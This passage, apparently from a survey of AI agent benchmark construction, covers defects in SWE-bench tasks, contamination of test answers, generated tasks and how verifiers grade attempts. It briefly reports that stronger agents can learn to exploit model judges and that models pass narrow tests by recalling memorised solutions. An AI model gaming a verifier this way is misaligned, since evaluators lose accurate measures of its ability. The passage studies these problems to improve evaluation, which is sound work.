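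An agent can fix this by adding a check for that case. However, the merged pull request also resolved two other issues, and according to its notes, the function now supports composite moduli (values of *p* that are not prime). The tests cover all three issues, but the instruction contains the text of only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the repair that the instruction described and then failed the tests for the other two. Jimenez and colleagues' procedure was supposed to join the texts of all the issues that a pull request resolves, which would have given the agent the descriptions of the other two.

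The 2026 version of SWE-rebench has the same problem. Its pipeline has a model list the functions and classes that the tests call, so that users can give agents this list along with the issue. The list would have fixed the Pylint task, though it would also have revealed part of the design, but it would not have supplied SymPy's two missing issues. A model also adds warning labels to tasks that appear to have unstated names, fragile tests or outside dependencies. In a sample of tasks of similar size, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28 percent of the unlabeled tasks and 8 percent of the labeled ones within three attempts.

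### Human screening and what it missed

OpenAI paid 93 developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then judged each task separately, rating problems with the clarity of the issue and the fairness of the tests from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). OpenAI removed any task that at least one developer rated 2 or higher on either question.

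The reviewers marked 38.3 percent of the tasks as underspecified and 61.1 percent as having tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3 percent of the tasks for these and other serious problems. About 540 remained, and OpenAI selected 500 of them, keeping as many as possible of those that would take a developer more than an hour. OpenAI acknowledges that judging each task by its worst rating probably removed some sound tasks.

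GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 percent on SWE-bench to 33.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the gain came from an easier mix of tasks, since fewer than 10 percent of the Verified tasks take over an hour. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as expected if many of the removed tasks were impossible.

Three human reviews per task would be very expensive for a set of 20,000, so Badertdinov and colleagues tried to automate the screening. For the first SWE-rebench, they trained a model on OpenAI's labels to predict whether a task's tests were fair and whether its issue was clear, then tested it on 413 held-out examples for each question. The model was right about the tests 67 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for always choosing the more common label. It was right about the issues 79 percent of the time, no better than always choosing the more common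 label.

SWE-rebench V2 discards an issue if any one of three models flags it as inadequate. In a test of the filter's prompt on OpenAI's labelled issues, 83 percent of the flags were correct, but they caught only about 10 percent of the underspecified issues. Three models should catch more than one does, but many tasks that OpenAI's reviewers would have removed probably remain.

The human review also missed many defective tasks. By early 2026 the leading score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9 percent and was rising slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one independently. Another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found material defects in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent).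 Of the 138, 35.5 percent had narrow tests, 18.8 percent had wide tests and 5.1 percent had other faults. Three reviewers had checked each of the 82 in 2024, including the Pylint and SymPy tasks, and had left it in, though any one of them could have had it removed.

The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which o3 did not solve consistently. Tests that reject correct work make models fail, so they are likely to be overrepresented in that sample. Across all 500 tasks, at least 82, or 16.4 percent, are defective. Unfair tests are probably rarer among the 362 unaudited tasks, because o3 solved those consistently. Weak tests could be more common there, since they help a model pass and so keep a task out of the sample.

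Even a 16.4 percent defect rate matters a great deal when the best models score about 80 percent. If no model could legitimately pass the 82 defective tasks, the highest fair score would be 83.6 percent, less than three points above the leading score at the time. Scores can also depend on where the benchmark runs. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on only the 484 of 500 tasks that the group validated on its own machines.

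### Solutions that models have already seen

Harvested tasks come from public code, which developers also use to train models. A model may therefore have seen the solution to a task before attempting it, a problem researchers call contamination. OpenAI warned of this when it released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, and the 2026 audit found clear signs of it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

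To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 test three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on every task in the set. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's description, solution and tests, and 15 turns to find prompts that would draw out the same details from the other model. All three models reproduced specific details of some descriptions or solutions. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini produced the exact change to a line of Django code. These examples prove that the models were trained on some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to any model's score.

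Contamination also makes defective tests harder to notice. When a test is so narrow that it requires the original function name, an agent that remembers the name can pass, while a correct solution that uses a different name fails. A model can therefore score higher because it has seen more of the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Dan and colleagues have since repaired.

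Continually collecting new tasks helps avoid contamination because a model cannot have learned a bug fix that programmers made after its training ended. SWE-bench-Live began with issues opened since January 2024. The SWE-rebench leaderboard marks a model's result as possibly contaminated if any of the issues predate the model's release. This rule is cautious because training ends before release.

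Models score lower on the newer tasks. One version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.7 percent of SWE-bench Verified and 21.3 percent of the SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. But people had screened only the Verified tasks, and Badertdinov and colleagues accept that unclear or unsolvable tasks may lower scores on an automatic benchmark. Zhang and colleagues' comparison is less open to this objection, because the same agents also did worse on SWE-bench-Live than on the original, unscreened SWE-bench. Those two sets still draw on different projects, which may differ in difficulty.

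Comparing older and newer tasks within one benchmark avoids most of these differences. On SWA-Bench, Vergopoulos and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 12.2 percent of tasks from before its training cutoff and 7.2 percent of those from after. If the cutoff made no difference, a drop that large would occur less than 3 percent of the time. However, this was the only significant result among six comparisons, and at least one such result would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. On SWEE-Bench, which uses less popular projects, GPT-4o's score hardly changed. The evidence that models remember particular solutions is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much this has inflated their scores.

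Builders have to keep collecting tasks because later models may train on the existing ones. The SWE-bench-Live team planned monthly updates, and SWE-bench-Live's website records an increase to 1,565 tasks in June 2025. Andriushchenko (2026), in *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*, lists 860 curated Python tasks, divided by month. But a month's supply can be too small for a precise comparison. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that the project has moved from small monthly updates to larger batches, and the batch for March to May 2026 had 110 tasks. In a batch of that size, a score of 50 percent is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

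Tests for new issues are also written to confirm one programmer's change, just as they were for old issues, so continual collection doesn't fix the problem of narrow or wide tests. OpenAI now favours having experts write tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the results, as in its benchmark GDPval. This reduces the risk that models have seen the answers, but it requires the labour that collecting existing work was meant to save.

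## Generating tasks from a known solution

Harvested tasks depend on work that someone has already done, and models may have seen the published answers. A model can invent new tasks instead, but if it also answers them, each reference answer is just one more attempt at the task. These answers will be least reliable on hard questions, which a benchmark needs most.

Many generators avoid this by starting with the solution. They carry out some actions, record the result, and then write an instruction that calls for that result. Similarly, a teacher can create a hard factoring exercise by multiplying two large primes, and already know the answer without having to factor the product.

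*Agent-World* (2026), which describes a system that produces training tasks for agents, uses both orders. In its graph-based method, a model rates how much each tool depends on the output of the others. The system then takes a random walk between tools, favouring strong dependencies, runs the resulting calls on a database, and has a model write a question from the results.

In its programmatic method, a model writes the question first and then a program to answer it. The system debugs the program until it runs without errors and stores the output as the answer. But a program can run without errors and still answer the wrong question, for example by including cancelled orders in a sales total. The system keeps a task only if an agent succeeds in at least two of five runs. This catches some mistakes, but the agent may misread the question in the same way as the model that wrote the program.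 The method is still useful because a simple chain of calls cannot express loops, conditions or totals over many records.

### Sampling the tools before writing the story

People who write customer-service tasks usually begin with a story and then work out which tools it needs. The resulting tasks can be less varied than they seem. The 50 airline tasks in a corrected version of τ²-bench use only 30 different sequences of tools, with an average of 2.8 calls. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) instead sample a sequence of tools first, then build the customer, the database and the instruction around it. They applied this method, TASTE, to the airline, retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench and called the new set τᶜ-bench.

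Most random sequences make no sense. An agent cannot usefully change the flights on a reservation it has just cancelled, for instance. TASTE therefore keeps two tables of three-call runs, one from sequences that a language model judged plausible and one from sequences that it judged implausible. When the model rejects a sequence, it also marks the calls at fault, and only runs that end in a marked call enter the second table. If *c* stands for the last two calls and *t* for a possible next one, the chance of choosing *t* is proportional to

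*S*⁺(*t* | *c*) / *S*⁻(*t* | *c*),

where *S*⁺ is the share of plausible runs starting with *c* that continue with *t*, and *S*⁻ is the same share among implausible runs. TASTE adds 0.1 to every count so that no share is zero. It also raises the ratio to a power that changes during training, which the following example leaves out.

Suppose the last two calls looked up a reservation and cancelled it, and the airline has 14 tools. The tables hold 20 plausible and 10 implausible runs that start this way. Of these, 8 plausible runs and no implausible ones continue by issuing a travel certificate, so the ratio for that call is (8.1/21.4)/(0.1/11.4), or about 43. No plausible runs and 9 implausible ones continue by changing the flights, which gives a ratio of about 0.006. The sampler will therefore choose the certificate more than 7,000 times as often as the flight change.

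In each of 3,000 training rounds, TASTE draws a sequence, has Gemini 3 Flash judge it and updates the tables. In the airline setting, the judge accepted 6.7 percent of sequences drawn uniformly at random, 16.7 percent when the tables held only sequences from the original tasks, and 86.7 percent after full training. The table of implausible runs raised the acceptance rate by 10 percentage points after 400 rounds and 20 points after 800.

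All three acceptance rates are multiples of 1/30, so each may come from as few as 30 sequences. If so, the last rate is uncertain by about 12 points either way. The rates also measure agreement with the judge used to train the sampler, and that judge was prompted to lean towards accepting unusual sequences, so they don't independently measure how many sequences a real customer might cause.

The trained sampler then draws 2,000 different sequences of up to 15 calls, from which TASTE selects as many as the original set had tasks: 50 for airline and 114 each for retail and telecom. It groups similar sequences and takes the most central member of each group, called the medoid. The distance between two sequences is the lowest total weight of the edits that turn one into the other. Inserting or deleting a call has a weight of 1. Swapping two tools has a weight of 0.33 if they have similar functions,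 such as searches for direct and one-stop flights, 0.66 if they only share the trait of reading data or of changing it, and 1 if one reads data and the other changes it. Two sequences that differ only in the kind of flight search therefore usually land in the same group, and only one becomes a task. If the judge rejects a medoid, TASTE tries the next closest member of the group.

A model then invents a customer and writes a step-by-step instruction. In a separate step, a model fills the database with the records that the calls need. A program checks that the records exist and the calls run, and a model compares the task with the company's policy. Finally, an agent has to complete the task using a shuffled, partly masked list of the calls. In the team's trial, nearly every task that passed this last check was valid.

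### One airline task from sequence to instruction

The finished task still isn't very hard, because the customer explains everything and cooperates. TASTE therefore has Gemini 3 Pro write a harder version. The model chooses tactics from a catalogue the team compiled, such as having the customer withhold information or demand something the policy forbids. It adds decoy records to the database, such as a fully booked flight on the right route, and rewrites the customer's script to exploit them. The calls and their arguments stay the same, so the reference solution does not need recalculating.

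In one example, the customer is Liam Cohen, a Gold member with a delayed flight from San Francisco to New York.

| Call in the fixed sequence | First instruction | Harder instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the customer | Gives his user ID | Knows his user ID |
| 2. Look up a reservation | Gives the reservation number | Tells the agent to find it; also has a booking to Newark |
| 3. Search one-stop flights | Asks for flights via Chicago on 5 June | Asks for the same |
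| 4. Change the flights | Chooses flights HAT500 and HAT600 and pays with a card on file | Names no flights; first insists on a card that is not on file |
| 5. List all airports | Wants the list for planning a holiday | Asks for the list |
| 6. Look up a reservation | Asks for details of his flight to Seattle | Makes no separate request |
| 7. Look up the customer | Asks the agent to recheck his membership | Claims to be a Platinum member |
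| 8. Change the baggage | Asks to add two bags, free for a Gold member in business class | Asks about adding two bags and whether there is a charge |
| 9. Search direct flights | Asks about a possible trip on 16 May | Asks for the same |
| 10. Issue a certificate | Asks for $50 for the delay | Demands $150, saying that three people were delayed |

The scenario includes the odd request to recheck his membership because the seventh call needs a reason. TASTE's prompt for writing scenarios requires every call to have a cause and the calls to work in only one order. The verifier is less strict because, as in τ-bench, it compares only the final databases. Only three of the ten calls (the fourth, eighth and tenth) change the database, so an agent that never lists the airports can still pass.

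If the harder version repeatedly fails its checks, TASTE tries a milder one and, if that fails too, keeps the first instruction.

### Coverage and scores compared with τ²-bench

Keren and colleagues measured coverage in three ways. In the airline tasks, the average edit distance between two sequences rose by 124 percent. The type-token ratio, which is the number of different runs of two to six calls divided by the total number of such runs, rose by 111 percent. A higher ratio means less repetition. Entropy, which is higher when the tasks use the tools more evenly, rose by 35 percent. The same three measures rose less in the other domains, by 45, 67 and 5 percent in retail and by 27, 87 and 12 percent in telecom.

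Longer sequences explain some of the gain in edit distance, because they contain more calls to edit. The average airline sequence grew from 2.8 calls to 11.4, and edit distance fell relative to length. The type-token ratio is better evidence of variety, since longer sequences normally contain more repetition.

Stored sequences can also overstate the variety that agents need, because the verifier ignores calls that only read data. The team therefore also measured the shortest successful run of each task, or the stored sequence if no agent succeeded. By this measure, the airline ratio still rose from 0.43 to 0.80.

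Asking a model for sequences worked fairly well by some measures. Of 100 airline sequences that GPT-6 Luna wrote, 56 were distinct, compared with 68 of 100 from TASTE's sampler. The average edit distance was 3.34 for GPT-6 Luna and 3.51 for the sampler, and GPT-6 Luna used the tools slightly more evenly. But its type-token ratio was much lower, at 0.49 against 0.84, so it reused the same short runs more often. The team did not check how many sequences from either method were plausible.

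Most agents scored much lower on the new tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent passed on a single attempt, first in the corrected version of τ²-bench and then in τᶜ-bench. Gemini 3 Flash simulated the customer.

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72 → 34 | 88 → 44 | 90 → 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 → 21 | 79 → 36 | 35 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57 → 49 | 92 → 59 | 55 → 44 |
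| Qwen-32B | 50 → 13 | 48 → 27 | 40 → 38 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49 → 41 | 47 → 47 | 53 → 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 → 64 | 67 → 54 | 81 → 72 |

When GPT-5.2 played the customer, Gemini 3 Flash's single-attempt scores in the three settings fell from 82–94 percent to 55–61 percent. The paper's summary reports a larger fall, to 28–61 percent, because the 28 percent is the share of airline tasks that the model passed in all three of its attempts.

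The harder customers and decoys seem to explain more of the fall than the wider range of tools. In the airline and retail settings, two agents' success rates were 36 to 55 percent lower on the versions Gemini had made harder than on the first versions of the same tasks. The team also applied TASTE to AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. Four agents passed 84 to 86 percent of the first versions and 50 to 60 percent of the harder ones. On a sample of AppWorld's original tasks, three of the agents had passed 75 to 88 percent and the fourth 42 percent, so new sequences alone had not made the tasks harder.

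### Breaking code that already works

In software, the solution can be code that already exists. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) installs the current version of a project, confirms that more than 80 percent of its tests pass, and then damages the code. If at least one test that passed before now fails, the damaged version becomes a task. The undamaged code is the reference solution, and the project's own tests are the verifier.

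The team made 50,137 tasks from 128 Python projects with about 20 hours of human labour, roughly what SWE-Gym's builders spent on each repository. They could do this because all the tasks from a project share one environment, whereas SWE-bench needs old versions of the software. They created bugs in five ways:

| Source of the bug | Candidates that broke a test | Tasks | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
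| A model edits a function to introduce a bug | 56.0% | 17,887 | 3 |
| A model rewrites a function from its header and description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 24 |
| A program makes a random change, such as removing a loop | 40.2% | 15,641 | 5 |
| A model undoes an old pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 | 14 |
| A program combines bugs from the same file or module | 96.9% | 10,092 | 11 |

A candidate can fail because the change broke nothing or because no test covers the change. The yield also depends on the language and the method. An extension to JavaScript kept only 6,099 of 35,697 candidates, or 17 percent, according to the project's website, SWE-bench (2026).

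Some SWE-bench tests are narrow because they require names that appear only in the solution. SWE-smith avoids this problem because its tests predate the bug, so most of the names they use should still be in the code the agent receives.

The instruction is less reliable. A model writes it from the code change, one randomly chosen failing test and the test output. The median task has six failing tests, and the median task with combined bugs has 15. If the instruction describes only one symptom, an agent can fix that symptom and still fail the other tests.

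Planted bugs may also differ from those that programmers make by accident. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-at-Scale* that asking a model for a bug tends to produce small changes with little connection to ordinary development. They reversed 13,407 real fixes and trained a small model to turn correct code into buggy code. Three engineers compared each generated bug with a real one from SWE-bench Verified and chose the one they would be more likely to meet at work. The engineers chose the generated bug 55.9 percent of the time, or 61.2 percent for a version that first describes the bug in words. The best result for SWE-smith's function-rewriting method was 51.8 percent.

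The result may be above 50 percent because the engineers were choosing bugs that looked typical, and real bugs are often peculiar. Four agents solved 17 to 37 percent of the tasks from the second version, compared with 70 to 97 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Some of that gap could come from vague instructions, since a model also writes the instructions.

### Building long tasks from short ones

Most desktop work has no tests that a generator could break. Xie and colleagues' AgentSynth instead builds a large task from a series of small ones that an agent has completed. A model with a randomly chosen persona looks at the screen and proposes a task that takes a few steps. An agent attempts it in at most ten actions, and another model checks the screenshots. If the agent succeeds, a model proposes the next small task based on the current state of the desktop. At the end, a model summarises the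 chain as a single instruction that leaves out the steps.

If the agent completes only part of a small task, a model rewrites the description to match the agent's recorded actions. For example, if the agent had to draw a chart and export it but only drew it, the revised task would be to draw a chart. This saves work that would otherwise be wasted.

The generating agent sees the result of each small task before it gets the next one, while the agent under evaluation has to plan the whole chain from one instruction. The system can therefore produce tasks that its own agents would probably fail if given the whole chain at once. The best agents in 2025 completed 18 percent of tasks made from one small task and 4 percent of those made from six.

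The solution is still only as reliable as the model that checks the screenshots. The model agreed with people on 88 of 100 sampled tasks. In another test, the team made successful results slightly wrong, for example by saving a file under an almost correct name, and the model accepted 12 percent of them.

*TaskCraft* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for research questions. A model opens a document, selects a fact and writes a question that names the document. For example, if Apple's annual report gives total revenue of $383.3 billion, the question asks for the total revenue in that report. The system keeps the question if an agent with tools finds the answer and a model without tools does not.

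To make a question harder, the system replaces a name in it with a description. "Who directed *Interstellar*?" becomes a question about the director of a science fiction film released on 7 November 2014. The agent must first identify the film, but the stored answer is still Christopher Nolan. The system can also combine two questions, such as one about Apple's earnings per share and one about its price-to-earnings ratio.

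The system accepts these extended questions without having an agent attempt them. Language models check only that the new description fits and that the answer isn't too easy to infer. This takes little compute and allows questions that the system's own agents couldn't answer, but any mistake in a link makes the stored answer wrong for the new question.

Answers from tools have a similar weakness when a model wrote the tools. *Agent-World* keeps a tool if it passes more than half of its tests. If a tool that should list only unpaid invoices also lists paid ones, it will produce a precise but wrong answer. Other agents using the same tool may well get the same answer, so repeated runs would not reveal the mistake.

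### Giving the author an advantage

A generator that has to solve its own tasks can normally make them only as hard as it can solve. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) therefore gave the task-writing agent tools that the evaluated agent did not have. The benchmark covered desktop software, including the 3D modelling program Blender. The task-writing agent could create the reference file with trimesh, a programming library for 3D shapes, while the evaluated agent had to work through Blender. Where possible, the task-writing agent also received written guidance on using each application.

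In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the instruction comes first. The authoring agent takes a goal from a tutorial or user forum, describes the desired result and then tries to build it. Wu and colleagues accept the task only if the agent succeeds and the verifier accepts the finished file and rejects altered versions of it. They made 153 of the benchmark's 255 tasks this way and took the other 102 from earlier benchmarks. The extra tools make the reference answer more reliable than the agent's own attempt in Blender would be, even though the instruction came first.

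In *AutoGym*, Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026) plan the question and the solution together. They argue that when a model writes a task in one go, the difficulty often comes only from convoluted wording, and somebody has to work out the right answer afterwards. Their system starts with a blueprint that specifies the steps to a correct answer, the data those steps require, the distractions and the criteria for passing. It then creates the data and runs the steps on them to calculate the answer.

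In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether the company's Asia-Pacific suppliers are "hitting the mark" this quarter. The steps in the blueprint are to select the region's metals deliveries for the quarter, calculate the share that arrived on time and compare it with the company's target. The system creates a log of 800 deliveries and a table of 200 policies. In the log, 78 of the 96 relevant deliveries (81.25 percent) were on time. The target is 90 percent, so the correct answer is that the suppliers are missing it.

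The blueprint also specifies the traps: a policy that sets an 85 percent target for a different measure, suppliers that have moved to another region, and a log that shows only 50 rows at a time. Because the system calculates the answer from the finished tables, it can detect when a trap has changed the result. A separate check looks for any "equally defensible outcome".

Many tasks still had defects. The team generated 350 office tasks with the harder settings, and 280 remained after three rounds of repair. A task counted as hard if Claude Opus 4.6's average score over eight runs was below 0.3. The share of hard tasks fell from 57 percent before the repairs (about 200 tasks) to 39 percent afterwards (about 110), which suggests that defects had caused much of the apparent difficulty. People then checked every remaining task.

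### What running the solution does not prove

Engineers call something correct by construction if the way they make it rules out a kind of error. A generator that runs its own solution rules out impossible end states, as long as the agent being evaluated has the same tools. If the solution uses a special library to build a 3D shape, that does not prove an agent could make the shape in Blender.

A solution can run and still break the policy, as in the τ²-bench airline task whose stored answer cancels reservations that don't qualify for cancellation, so TASTE also has a model compare each task with the policy.

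A successful run also doesn't show that the instruction asks for the end state. In the harder version of Liam Cohen's task, he only asks about adding two bags and whether there is a charge, but the stored solution adds them. If the simulated customer learns that the bags are free, thanks the agent and moves on, the agent has no reason to add them and fails. The original instruction clearly requested the bags, so the rewriting introduced this problem even though the calls stayed the same.

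The same rewriting removed the flight numbers. If the database contains two suitable one-stop flights through Chicago, the agent may book the one that the stored solution doesn't use. Keren and colleagues inspected the 15 tasks in τᶜ-bench that no agent had solved and judged all of them valid. That inspection could easily miss an ambiguous task, because some agents would choose the expected flight and pass.

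More than one answer can be right even when the stored answer is true. The question about a science fiction film released on 7 November 2014 is meant to identify *Interstellar*. Disney's *Big Hero 6*, an animated film about a boy and his robot, opened in the United States the same day and had different directors. When people reviewed 60 of TaskCraft's simple questions, they found that the answer was accurate for 95 percent but that only 83.3 percent had a single answer. They judged 82.3 percent of a sample of 48 extended questions to be valid extensions.

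The purchasing example also has a second defensible answer, despite AutoGym's check. Twelve deliveries in the log carry the label "Precision Metals", which the company has retired, and the verifier requires the agent to leave them out. A careful analyst might include them, because renaming a category does not change what the suppliers delivered. The analyst would still find that the suppliers missed the 90 percent target, since at most 90 of the 108 deliveries could have been on time. But the verifier also requires an on-time rate within one percentage point of 81.25 percent, and the analyst's rate would be in that range only if 9 or 10 of the 12 extra deliveries were on time.

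A task can be clear and have only one answer, yet ask for something that nobody would want. In one of TASTE's retail tasks, the stored sequence contains three calls for the list of product categories. The first instruction has the customer ask for the list, ask again to make sure she didn't miss anything, and ask a third time because she accidentally closed it. The harder version mentions the list only once, so the agent no longer has any reason to make two of the calls. All three remain in the stored sequence and add to the benchmark's measured variety.

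Reviewers rated 91 percent of a sample of AgentSynth's tasks as feasible and realistic, so pointless tasks need not be common. Running the tasks cannot identify the pointless ones, because a useless request runs as well as a useful one. Wu and colleagues use tutorials and forums, which give better evidence that somebody wants the result. But this limits the benchmark to things people have already written about, so it may miss the unusual combinations of tools that TASTE can find.

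## Writing the verifier that decides whether an attempt passed

A verifier has to grade attempts nobody has seen yet, many of which will use a different approach from the stored solution or leave the task unfinished. It can run the agent's work, compare the final state with a stored one, test particular properties or ask a model to judge. These methods rely on different evidence, so they are prone to different errors.

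### Four ways to grade one spreadsheet

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,000 generated desktop tasks. In one task, the agent must calculate sales commissions in a workbook with 20 records. The rate is 10 percent on monthly sales above 20,000, 8 percent on sales of at least 10,000, and 5 percent otherwise. The agent must use a nested IF formula for the rates, calculate each commission, and add a summary sheet with formulas for total sales, total commission and the average commission rate.

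Unit tests run the agent's work on chosen inputs and check the outputs. A test could put 10,000 and then 20,000 in the sales column, recalculate the workbook and check that the rate is 8 percent both times. This tests the boundaries even if no record in the file falls on one. But an agent that accidentally overwrote a real sales figure would still pass, because the test replaces those figures.

A comparison of final states checks the finished workbook against a stored copy, so it would catch the overwritten figure. It can also reject correct work, because the stored copy contains only one answer even when the instruction allows more than one. The "average commission rate" could mean the average of the 20 rates, or total commission divided by total sales. For two people with sales of 30,000 and 5,000, the first method gives 7.5 percent and the second about 9.3 percent.

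Property checks test individual facts about the final state and ignore everything else. For this task, they include whether the new headers are bold, whether cell D2 contains an IF formula, and whether the copied formulas give the right values for sample low, middle and high sales figures. If no check reads row 17, an agent that typed a wrong rate there would pass.

A model judge receives a rubric, a written list of criteria, and decides from evidence such as screenshots whether the attempt meets each one. If an agent typed "8%" into spreadsheet cells instead of writing a formula, the screen would look the same, so a judge that saw only the screen could pass the attempt. Wei and colleagues give the example of an agent that typed two words into one cell when the task required two adjacent cells, but the sheet still looked plausible in the screenshot.

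*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team, describes the choice of verifier as a three-way trade-off. Unit tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. Model judges cover more, but a stronger agent can learn to exploit them. Expert review avoids both problems but is too slow to use at scale.

Model judges also have biases unrelated to the quality of the work. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) cites evidence that an answer's position and length influence them, and that they can reverse their choice between two pieces of code when the order changes. A rubric helps only if its criteria are sound, and *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) found that some generated criteria were redundant or required too specific a solution.

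For OpenComputer, people graded 120 finished attempts. The coded property checks matched their grades on 113, and a model judge given the action log and a selection of screenshots matched them on 95. The comparison favours code somewhat, because Wei and colleagues had already removed 17 tasks with criteria that code could not check reliably, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes.

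### Generating checks from an application's internal state

Wei and colleagues write property checks in bulk by first having a coding agent build inspection endpoints for each application. An endpoint is a small command that reports part of the application's state as structured data. Some endpoints read a spreadsheet through the office program's programming interface, and others query a browser's database or read saved files. The 33 applications average 17.7 endpoints each, and a typical task combines about seven checks.

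The task generator proposes tasks without looking at the endpoints, so that it doesn't favour tasks that are easy to check. If checking a task requires a fact that no endpoint returns, the system writes a new endpoint.

The system then looks for faulty checks by running a strong agent on easy tasks and comparing the checks' verdicts with those of a model judge. The two disagreed on 159 of 450 runs, and Wei and colleagues traced 76 of these disagreements to the checks. The system repaired 68 of these 76 within three rounds. In one case, an agent had correctly tagged three photographs in the program darktable, but four of the ten checks failed because they looked for the tags in a database file where darktable no longer kept them. The verifier counted the resulting error as a failure by the agent.

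These repairs raised agreement with people on the 120 graded attempts from 85 to 94 percent. But the process can't find a mistake that the checks and the judge share. If the judge is wrong, the system could also loosen a correct check.

In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) get access to internal state by rebuilding the software. A coding agent copies a real website from screenshots and gives the copy its own database and a programming library for querying it. A model then writes each task with a validation program that calculates the answer.

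One task on a copy of an apartment-listing site asks for the name and price of the cheapest listing in Columbus, Ohio. The validation program requests the city's listings sorted by price and takes the first. The agent's answer must include the program's output, "Reed-Hill Apartments". The team produced 7,400 tasks on 149 sites this way, at an average cost of $3.60 per site.

Human reviewers checked a sample of about 30 tasks and found that 90 percent could be carried out, but only 76 percent of the verifiers judged correctly. Because the sample was small, the second figure is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. Most of the errors arose because resetting a site filled its database with different random data, which made the stored answers out of date. Rerunning the validation program corrects these answers.

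### Verifiers that run and verifiers that are right

*SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates desktop tasks using two models. One proposes a task and writes its verifier while interacting with a live desktop. The other judges whether the instruction is clear and the verifier's logic makes sense. Each task also undergoes a rule check and a trial on the desktop, which tests whether the goal is reachable and the verifier responds correctly. If a task fails, the system repairs it and tries again. Each accepted task costs about a dollar.

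With the whole loop, 94.5 percent of the verifiers ran. The share fell to 86.2 percent without the rule check, 78.1 percent without the repair model and 62.3 percent without the judge.

A verifier can run without errors and still give the wrong verdict. Experts therefore reviewed 160 attempts, ten from each of 16 groups of tasks, and agreed with the verifiers on 82.5 percent of them. In the operating-system group, the experts judged all ten attempts correct, while the verifiers rejected four.

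| | Experts: correct | Experts: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier passes | 100 | 11 | 111 |
| Verifier fails | 17 | 32 | 49 |
| Total | 117 | 43 | 160 |

Most of the attempts were correct, so a useless verifier that passed everything would still have agreed with the experts 73 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance if the verifier and the experts passed attempts at the same rates as before, but independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

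Here *p*ₒ is (100 + 32)/160 = 0.825. The chance that both would pass an attempt is (111/160) × (117/160) = 0.507, and the chance that both would fail it is (49/160) × (43/160) = 0.082. These sum to *p*ₑ = 0.590 when added before rounding. Kappa is therefore (0.825 − 0.590)/(1 − 0.590), or about 0.57.

Kappa doesn't show which kind of error is more common. The verifiers failed 17 correct attempts and passed 11 wrong ones, but there were far more correct attempts, so the error rates were 15 percent for correct attempts and 26 percent for wrong ones. The second rate would matter more on a hard benchmark. If an agent truly succeeded on 20 percent of tasks, verifiers with these error rates would give it a score of about 38 percent. This is a rough estimate because the 26 percent comes from only 43 wrong attempts.

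### How Veritas writes a verifier without seeing a solution

Zhang and colleagues designed Veritas for tasks that arrive without a verifier. It gives a coding agent the instruction and the starting environment, but no reference solution, official tests or attempts. On τ²-bench, the agent also sees the task author's note about what the task is meant to test, but not the airline's policy. Veritas adds three things to OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent.

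The first addition is an evidence header, which lists what the verifier can read when it runs. It also contains an instruction for the coding agent to leave a requirement unchecked if nothing on the list could show whether an attempt met it. One banking task requires the customer-service agent to verify the identity of a customer named Yuki Nakamura. The researchers took a successful attempt and removed the call that records this check. The conversation still contained her date of birth, so the verifier written by plain OpenCode passed the attempt. Veritas's verifier required the record in the database and rejected the attempt.

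Veritas also supplies a library of 19,603 rules, mostly about finance and law, which the coding agent can search when the verifier will have access to messages from the agent being tested. An airline task shows how this can help. Mia Kim, a silver member, wants to use her full free baggage allowance on a basic economy ticket, and the policy allows her one bag. Another coding agent, Claude Code, searched the database, found that no basic economy booking had a bag, and wrote a verifier that required zero bags and so rejected a correct booking.

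When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code the same additions, it found a rule that silver members get two free bags in ordinary economy and correctly guessed that basic economy allows one. But the rule came from another task in the same benchmark, and builders working in a new field would have no such tasks to consult.

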